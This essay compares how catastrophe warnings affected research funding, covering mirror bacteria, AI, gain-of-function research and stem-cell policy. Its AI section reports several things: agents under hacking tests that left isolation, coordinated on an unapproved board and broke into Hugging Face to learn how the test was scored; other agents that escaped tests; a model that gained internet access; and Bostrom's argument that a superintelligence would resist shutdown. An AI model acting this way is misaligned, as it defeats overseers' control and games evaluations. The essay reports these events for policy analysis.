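Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies the risks of biotechnology. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, began funding this work in 2019, and someone there had suggested looking into mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried as he read about it. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he then asked.

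By early 2024, a larger group, including Adamala and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jack Szostak, was trying to disprove the danger. They spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason mirror bacteria would be harmless. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer. "And we failed." Glass joined after Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy visited him. As they went through the arguments, he began to feel ill at the thought that his work of the past 20 years might be helping to make a catastrophe possible.

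Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, helped choose the question and pay for the answer, so the group's reasoning should be checked carefully. But many of the people it convinced had good reasons to want the opposite answer. Four of the five scientists in the San Diego announcement signed the 2024 article, and Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells. NSF's award had ended in August 2023, so they probably gave up a long-term goal and the chance of future grants rather than existing funding.

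Before they published, members of the group briefed officials at the White House, NIH, NSF and the United Nations, and in the British and Singaporean governments. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly. Glass says they were trying "to not blindside anybody".

### What they asked for

*Science* released the article on 12 December 2024, together with a 299-page technical report. Its signatories worked in nine countries, including China. They made four main recommendations:

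- Nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones designed to die outside the laboratory, unless "compelling evidence" emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria should not be permitted, and funders should make clear that they will not support it.
- Steps should be taken to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
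- Policymakers and others should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and adopting further laws.

They wanted no new restrictions on making mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for other purposes, such as drugs, and said that much of the research on ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cells should continue. They also suggested studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria, provided that nobody made the bacteria or their key components.

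This request was narrow, but it was stricter than the temporary moratorium of 1974 because the mirror-life group set no end date. The group also rejected the Asilomar solution of using weakened bacteria, because somebody could remove a mirror bacterium's weaknesses and laboratories have accidents even with the strictest precautions.

The group had to decide whether to publicise the danger at all, since a warning might give somebody the idea. The *Technical report on mirror bacteria* defends the decision to do so by arguing that a terrorist could do little with the warning for years, while well-meaning scientists and funders could stop at once. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. Without a warning, those scientists and funders would probably go on developing the technology until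 it was within reach of people who meant harm.

The mirror-life group could describe the danger at length because it gave its warning before there was a working method to hide. In the bird flu dispute, by contrast, the dangerous viruses already existed. The group's long technical report also let specialists check the case step by step, whereas Drexler's grey goo warning had been very brief.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

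The group had promised discussions in 2025, and several meetings followed. In June, nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where the scientists and ethicists judged that mirror life poses significant risks. There were also workshops on governance in May and on technical questions in Manchester in September. That month, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the 2024 recommendations, as *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* notes.

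Funders also followed the article's recommendation. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports basic science, announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. Renaissance Philanthropy, which organises funding for science projects, published a similar statement in November 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

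In their 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for international "red lines". An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created", and the British government committed to work on the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). None of these statements is binding, but the US policy of July 2026 has more force because its ban on federal funding covers the creation of mirror organisms. The warning is very likely why the policy includes them, since few officials would have heard of mirror organisms before 2024.

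There was little funding to withdraw, as the main NSF award had finished more than a year before the article appeared. No funder is known to have cancelled a grant because of the article. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) in BBC Science Focus reported no known team working to create a mirror organism. New money has gone into studying the danger instead. Open Philanthropy, Sloan and other donors support the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which members of the group set up to organise discussions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers scientists grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules or which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria.

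Mirror bacteria were also fairly easy to give up because they had few likely uses. The most plausible was manufacturing mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. No company was selling a product that depended on the bacteria. The quick agreement among funders is good evidence that they found the warning credible, but it doesn't show that they would have given up something valuable.

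### Doubts about the danger

Some scientists think the group exaggerated the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and should work on mirror bacteria. Chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily, he said. He expects drug-resistant germs and viruses that jump from animals to be much more dangerous. Other critics point out that some sugar chains on natural germs already come in both forms, and the immune system recognises both.

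The 2024 article answers part of this. Nobody could give even a good antibiotic to every wild animal and plant, so medicine would protect only a fraction of what was at risk. WHO adds that few existing antibiotics would work and that mirror bacteria might become resistant to new ones. Perrin's point about the immune system is harder to dismiss. The article claims that mirror proteins don't *reliably* cause an antibody response, so a strong response in some studies doesn't contradict it. Both sides are also reasoning from isolated molecules to a whole bacterium, which carries many different molecules and grows.

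Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that anyone will make mirror organisms soon and isn't sure they would do harm. He told Ornes they were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but he wants more research because so much is unknown. Participants in a workshop at the US National Academies also found significant gaps in the evidence, especially on how mirror organisms would compete with natural ones.

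Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously tried to refute the central argument. In his view, the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst, and no economic benefit could justify even a small risk of losing humanity's whole future. That last argument would rule out almost any new technology if people applied it to every imaginable catastrophe. It is more persuasive here because the group has described a specific mechanism and the benefits of mirror bacteria are so small, so even a person who thinks the danger is unlikely can agree that nobody should make them.

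The doubts will be hard to settle. Biologists were able to test their fears about recombinant DNA with the polyoma experiments on mice. The equivalent test for mirror life would require a mirror bacterium, which the group wants nobody to make. Experiments with mirror molecules could show that some immune defences work better than the group feared, but it is unclear how much of this would count as the "compelling evidence" the group asks for in its article.

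### Where to draw the line

Most of the practical disagreement is about ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs, perhaps much more efficiently than chemists can, but it would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. The 2024 article did not name ribosomes among the components that nobody should make, and people who accept its main conclusion disagree about them.

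| Person | Where to draw the line |
|---|---|
| Kate Adamala | Before mirror ribosomes |
| Paul-Enguerrand Fady, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Preferably before mirror ribosomes, but he could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell |
| Ting Zhu, Westlake University, China | After mirror ribosomes, between mirror molecules and living mirror organisms |

Adamala thinks that going from a mirror ribosome to a self-copying organism would be fairly straightforward, but Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, sees a fundamental gap between the two. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), published in *Nature*, is the best-known case against the alarm. Zhu argues that mirror life is far beyond the reach of present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. He would rather have guidelines for all unnatural molecules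 that might harm health, whether or not they are mirror images.

Like Zhu, the 2024 group said that mirror life was at least a decade away. Common estimates run from 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) gives the same range. The two sides disagree about what to do in that time. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 article, argues that a limit on research set just short of disaster would come too late, because even a small violation would put the world at risk. He also says that research is eroding some of the possible limits while people discuss them.

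Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so a ban on all mirror chemistry would hurt him as well as Zhu. He thinks mirror life is an easier case than most technologies because its useful and dangerous parts are largely separate. That is true of simple mirror molecules and whole bacteria, but a mirror ribosome could be both useful and dangerous.

How much a ban on mirror ribosomes would hold back medicine depends on whether drug makers need them. WHO expects that improved chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. If so, medicine would lose little from a ban. If Zhu is right about the efficiency of mirror ribosomes, some useful drugs might be too expensive to make without them. People could investigate this by comparing costs and likely demand, without building anything dangerous.

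Other proposals avoid the ribosome question. Fady suggests starting with a global moratorium that hardly anyone would oppose, on research that explicitly aims to create mirror cells, and settling the harder cases at later conferences. Governments could also limit what DNA companies sell, letting customers buy a few mirror genes but nothing close to a whole genome. A limit on length would be easier to enforce than a rule about scientists' intentions.

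Zhu worries that restrictions will spread to harmless chemistry. The 2024 group explicitly opposed new limits on that chemistry, but the people who give a warning don't write the rules that follow, as the tuberculosis researchers learned when NIH suspended their projects in 2025. The 2026 US policy could raise a similar problem for mirror chemistry, because it requires independent review of work that "could potentially" lead to a forbidden result. A mirror ribosome might meet that description for a reviewer who agreed with Adamala but not for one who agreed with Zhu.

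## Artificial intelligence: catastrophe warnings alongside rising investment

The scientists who warned about mirror life gave up a project with little funding and few likely uses. Computer scientists have warned for much longer that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and AI has become one of the best-funded technologies in history.

People who warn of an AI catastrophe are usually worried about capability research, in which researchers try to build AI systems that can do more. They usually want more safety research, in which researchers work to make such systems do what people intend and to find out when they don't. The two are hard to separate because the same companies do both and some methods serve both purposes. For example, training AI models on people's judgements of their answers began largely as safety research and later helped turn chatbots into products.

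### From Turing to OpenAI

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the first warnings in 1951. AI Impacts quotes his prediction that intelligent machines would improve their thinking by conversing with each other, and that eventually "we should have to expect the machines to take control". According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought such machines were "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if they arrived at all. There was hardly any research on them at the time, and Turing didn't call for it to stop.

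For decades, few people outside a small research community discussed the danger. In 2014 *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought it to a much larger audience. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would have reason to prevent them from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would stop it from achieving that goal. He warned that if its makers had specified the goal badly, they might never be able to correct it.

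The same year, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in The Huffington Post that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last. Wilczek's letter to *Scientific American* had set off the collider scare in 1999.

Some of the people who took these warnings seriously decided to build the technology themselves. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the investor Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December, Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They expected somebody to build very capable AI eventually, and wanted the builder to be an organisation that put the public's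 interests first.

Anthropic began in a similar way. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 to focus on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). It does a good deal of safety research but also builds some of the world's most capable models, so in both cases a warning about capability research led to more of it.

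### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the warnings soon became front-page news. In March 2023, many leading AI scientists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

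In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement didn't call for a halt to AI development, so they could sign it without changing their plans.

No moratorium followed the March letter. AI Impacts pointed out that Google announced its "largest and most capable" model that December. The signatories couldn't calculate limits on the risk as the collider physicists had, because AI researchers had no agreed method for estimating it. In a survey that AI Impacts cites, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% to 10%, but individual experts' estimates ranged from about 1% to near certainty.

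### Did the warnings attract money?

Altman has suggested that the warnings sped up the technology. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned for years that such a system would probably kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the British company DeepMind get funded, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI (tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

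Altman was needling a critic, so the superlative deserves some scepticism. But he was there when OpenAI began, and his 2015 blog post shows he was thinking about the danger. The claim about DeepMind is also plausible, because its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference Yudkowsky helped to start.

AI companies were raising far less money at the time of these events than they do now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives yearly totals for worldwide corporate investment in AI, including takeovers and share sales as well as private funding.

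| Year | Event | Corporate investment in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | | $15 billion |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book | $19 billion |
| 2015 | OpenAI founded | $25 billion |
| 2021 | Anthropic founded | $361 billion |
| 2022 | ChatGPT released | $253 billion |
| 2023 | The two public statements | $201 billion |
| 2024 | | $253 billion |
| 2025 | | $582 billion |

Bostrom's book made no visible difference to total investment, which grew by 31% in 2014 and by 34% in 2015, the first full year after publication. Investment fell by a fifth in 2023, the year of the two statements, but they are unlikely to be the reason because it had already fallen by 30% the year before. It more than doubled in 2025.

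Anthropic's early funding gives better evidence than world totals of why particular investors backed an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on catastrophic risks, led its first round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who also funded such research, led a $580 million round in 2022. Concern about catastrophe very likely helped Anthropic raise this money. But *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion in total by the time it filed to sell shares to the public, so these two rounds made up about half of one percent of its funding.

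Commercial results are a much simpler explanation for the rest of the investment. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. More than 11,900 customers were paying it at least $100,000 a year. Stanford HAI estimates that about 53% of people were using generative AI, which produces text and images, within three years of its mass-market launch. The personal computer and the internet spread more slowly.

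The early money may still have mattered more than its size suggests. OpenAI, which started the chatbot boom, might not have existed without the warnings. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind these chatbots, in 2017, and Google had the money and computers to develop it. Without OpenAI, somebody would probably have built similar products within a few years. The warnings therefore seem to have influenced which companies lead the field, and perhaps how early the boom began, more than how much money is now invested in AI.

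Investment in AI kept growing in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $720 billion on equipment and buildings that year, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). They spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Venture investors put a record $510 billion into companies of all kinds in the first half, according to Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates* (2026). AI's share of venture funding was almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). These figures overlap with each other and with the investment Stanford HAI counts, so they can't be added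 together.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls the existential threat nonsense and argues that companies and commentators have learned to use people's taste for apocalypse to get attention.

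Others accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers supported because it would make them rich. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) describes his fury at the AI "doomer" movement. Andreessen himself invests in AI start-ups, which strict rules could hurt.

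These critics disagree about how the warnings would affect regulation. *Nature* argued that they would lead to too little, while Lewis and Andreessen feared too much. A company might benefit from either result, but the critics can't all be right about which one to expect. The charge also doesn't fit many of the people who gave the warnings. Russell and Bengio were university scientists, and the pause proposed in the March letter would have cost the leading companies money.

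The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously, so setting the danger aside requires a much higher standard of proof than investigating it. He also thought *Nature* was wrong to attack scientists' motives when it had no comparable body of experts behind its own view.

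Price suggested commercial flying as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the chance of an accident is roughly one in 10 million per flight. The median estimate in the survey of AI researchers is at least half a million times higher. That estimate is a guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above Price's limit. His argument is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show whether talking about the danger attracts investors.

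When Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, its prospectus warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The warning is weak evidence of advertising, because US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei promised an "age of miracles" in a video for investors, but also spoke of carefully addressing everything that could go wrong. The $83 price was above the company's expected range of $70 to $78.

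Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day after a public statement called the company "not a safe AI company". The initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed up 17%, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The warnings clearly didn't deter these investors. Nothing suggests that the danger attracted them either, as the company's growth could explain their interest: its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier.

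### The safety institutes change their names

Safety research had more trouble with its reputation than capability research did. After the 2023 warnings, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, and the British and US governments each set up an AI safety institute to test the most capable models. But by early 2025, the word "safety" had become unwelcome in Washington. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

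The same week, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the US institute had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". By then "AI safety" could mean preventing human extinction, preventing discrimination or stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. Republicans who associated the last two with censorship had a reason to drop the term even if they had never thought about extinction. The catastrophe warnings had helped make the term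 prominent, but they were probably not the main reason it became unpopular, since the agreement also dropped "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".

A new name doesn't necessarily mean less money. The US institute had little funding to cut, since Congress had given it at most $10 million for 2024. Neither government closed its institute, and the British one was still doing demanding work at the end of 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The institute could have done this work on a reduced budget, so a cut is still possible, but a government that wanted to exclude safety research is unlikely to have kept paying for such tests.

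### The break-in and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

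OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It restarted the training without live internet access and with a system for quickly halting a model.

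Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

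Anthropic's critics had wanted much more. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement of 18 November, whose signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week (*AISN #86*, November 2026). Amodei's announcement came 12 days after the statement, but the timing alone doesn't show that the statement caused it.

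### The White House and Congress

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 29 September, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The administration, which had previously dropped the word "safety", was now using a term very close to the title of Bostrom's book.

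The accord has led six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to agree to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But the president still opposed strict rules. Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

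Members of Congress proposed to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
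| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (Reason, November 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). None of the four bills had become law by early December.

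### Incidents and scenarios

One break-in seems to have influenced some decisions more than decades of warnings did. OpenAI's September pause was a direct response to an incident. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The European Commission was reportedly planning to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic after they disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. To act, a regulator or a court needs something that has already happened rather than a scenario.

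The White House is a less clear case. Trump made his "hoax" remark two months after the break-in, so the incident had not convinced him by then. He may have changed his mind in the following two weeks, or he may have seen no conflict between dismissing the risk of extinction and signing voluntary commitments.

Scenarios also had effects by themselves. The British and US institutes grew out of the 2023 warnings, although no comparable incident had occurred. The Sanders bill bans a kind of system that Bostrom described and nobody is known to have built. As with gain-of-function research, the earlier warnings gave lawmakers ideas and definitions that they could use once events had made them angry or afraid. Researchers also kept issuing new warnings, including one from Paul Christiano that gave a date for the danger.

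Much of the political pressure on AI was unrelated to catastrophe. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026 (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*). These complaints could restrict capability research quite effectively, since training a large model takes a large data centre, but the catastrophe warnings would not be the cause.

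### Has anyone excluded AI research?

Funding for AI capability research reached record levels after the warnings became famous, and the companies that halted some of their work did so only for weeks. Unlike molecular manufacturing, this research has not been excluded from funding, because AI has customers. A government agency could quietly leave Drexler's designs out of its budget, but no agency or review panel controls most of the money for AI.

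Safety research fits the pattern better, but only partly. In 2025 US officials treated its name as an embarrassment, much as chemists had treated Drexler's name. *Nature* called talk of extinction "fearmongering" and contrasted it with "serious discussion about actual risks", which is boundary work in Gieryn's sense. But the institutes survived, and a year later the White House was asking companies to set up safety teams. Funding for safety research is harder to determine. Stanford HAI groups AI infrastructure, models, research and governance in a single category, which received $143.2 billion of private investment in 2025. Almost any amount of safety funding could go unnoticed in a total that large.

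Investment in AI may still fall. The Straits Times reported that investors were growing nervous about the huge sums involved, and Chang reported that they were watching for returns. If investment does fall, disappointing profits would be a likelier cause than the warnings, which people on both sides will be tempted to blame or praise.

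## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Who warned | Did the technology exist? | What they asked for | Money | Standing | How the forecast fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists in the field | Yes | A pause on two kinds of experiment, then rules | Grew quickly | Survived a political fight | No documented harm |
| Molecular manufacturing | Its main advocate | No | Early planning and safeguards | No focused US programme | Low among chemists | Untested, partly retracted |
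| Particle colliders | Members of the public and a few physicists | Yes | A halt, or a stricter review | No visible loss | Unharmed | No disaster |
| Gain-of-function research | Mostly scientists from other fields | Yes | A halt until someone had assessed the risk | Paused in 2014, banned from federal funding in 2026 | Badly damaged in politics | Unsettled, like the origin of Covid-19 |
| Mirror life | Scientists, some of whom had worked towards it | No | That nobody create it or fund attempts to | Little to lose, but funders now refuse | Fell from exciting to unacceptable | Untested |
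| Artificial intelligence | Computer scientists, philosophers and company heads | Partly | Anything from more safety research to a six-month pause | Record investment | High, though "safety" lost favour in Washington | Incidents but no catastrophe |

Three of these research lines kept or gained money after the warning. The other three lost it, or lost the prospect of getting it.

### Six explanations

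Several features of the cases might explain the difference. The answers below are rough, and some are debatable.

| | Recombinant DNA | Molecular manufacturing | Colliders | Gain-of-function | Mirror life | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept or gained money** | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Already gave useful results | Yes | No | Only for physics | Disputed | No | Yes |
| A rival group gained from its exclusion | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
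| The risk could be measured | Later | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| The people warning controlled the work | Yes | No | No | Only in 2012 | Largely | Partly |
| The request was narrow | Yes | Yes | Varied | At first | Yes | Varied |
| A disaster followed | No | No | No | A pandemic, cause unsettled | No | No |

Useful results come closest to explaining which fields kept their funding. Almost any biologist could use recombinant DNA, and AI has paying customers, while molecular manufacturing and mirror bacteria offered only the hope of future uses. But colliders kept their funding even though they had no practical use and the Brookhaven machine had not yet produced any results when the scare began. Colliders fit the explanation if discoveries in physics count as useful, but then gain-of-function research becomes the exception, because the government banned its funding even though its results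 appeared in *Science* and *Nature*.

Only molecular manufacturing had rivals who clearly benefited from its exclusion, since chemists and materials scientists were competing for the same budget under the same name. Mirror life is the best counterexample, because nobody was waiting to take over the grants of the scientists who gave it up.

The AI case suggests that a research field can keep its funding even when its risk can't be measured. Experts still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, yet investors have put record sums into it. Recombinant DNA is a similar case, because NIH was already funding the work before anyone had tested whether the bacteria could spread a tumour virus. A risk calculation probably helps most when funders already want to continue, as they did with the colliders.

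Uncertainty about a technology's risks doesn't always protect its funding either. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll at a meeting of 125 people, many of whom worked in university biosafety programmes or federal oversight. When asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% didn't know, 27% said moderately risky and 34% said very or extremely risky. 42% were unsure whether to prohibit research aimed at creating it. Several funders were confident enough to refuse such research, perhaps because they gave up so little by refusing.

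Whether the people giving a warning control the work seems to affect funding less than it affects whether a pause holds. Biologists in 1974, flu researchers in 2012 and mirror-life researchers in 2024 all stopped work without a law requiring it. AI is again the exception, because the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction and could have halted their own training, but have paused for only weeks at a time. A company that stops alone may fall behind, whereas Berg's group could reasonably expect other laboratories to stop too.

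Colleagues agree more easily to a narrow request. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning called themselves "passionate defenders" of research with as few limits as possible, and presented mirror bacteria as a rare exception. But the restrictions that follow may be broader than the request. Critics of gain-of-function research asked in 2014 for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, and the 2026 ban can apply to work on any biological agent. The 2023 request for a six-month AI pause was also fairly narrow, but the companies ignored it.

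A research line can lose its funding without a disaster, as mirror life shows. Even gain-of-function research first had its funding halted long before the pandemic. That halt was less strict than the 2026 ban. Agency heads could exempt research they considered "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

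None of the six explanations fits every case. A looser one fits better: a line of research kept its funding if people with influence over that funding would have lost something by stopping. Biologists and investors wanted recombinant DNA, physicists wanted a collider they had already built, and companies wanted AI. Molecular manufacturing and mirror life had few such defenders. Virologists defended gain-of-function research, but they had little influence over the administration that banned it. This explanation may fit better only because it is easy to decide who had influence once the outcome is known.

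### What a funding rule does without a warning

Studying a funding rule that was not prompted by a catastrophe warning helps separate the effects of warnings from those of funding rules. Any effect in such a case must come from the rule or the politics around it.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. He objected on ethical grounds because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos. Scientists could use federal money to study existing groups of cells, called lines, but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not restrict private or state funding.

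Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started with 16 important papers on these cells, which NIH had listed in a report shortly before the decision. To gauge how much research was building on these discoveries, they counted later papers that cited the 16, up to 2007, and separated those by American authors from those by foreign authors.

A falling American share alone would not have shown that the rule was to blame, because other countries were expanding their research in general. The researchers therefore did the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. This was also an exciting new field in which Americans had made a breakthrough in 1998, but the stem-cell rule did not apply to it. If American work fell behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect.

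American stem-cell research was an estimated 35% to 40% below its expected level. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002 and 2003, but averaged only 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The large fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to a rule announced that August. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most of that year's papers must have come from work that began before the announcement. The new administration had put stem-cell grant applications on hold while it reviewed the policy, and scientists didn't know what it would decide. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the rule, may have discouraged some of the work. The rule in fact allowed the first federal grants for research on these cells, which were worth about $24 million in 2005.

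The recovery was uneven. Output fell by about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other institutions, and the leading universities had almost fully recovered soon after 2003. They found it easier than other institutions to raise private money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State governments also offered money, but their first grants came in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

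A more reassuring study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall effect on American research. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. American authors contributed to 34% of them, compared with 29% of papers on other stem cells and 34% of papers on RNA interference.

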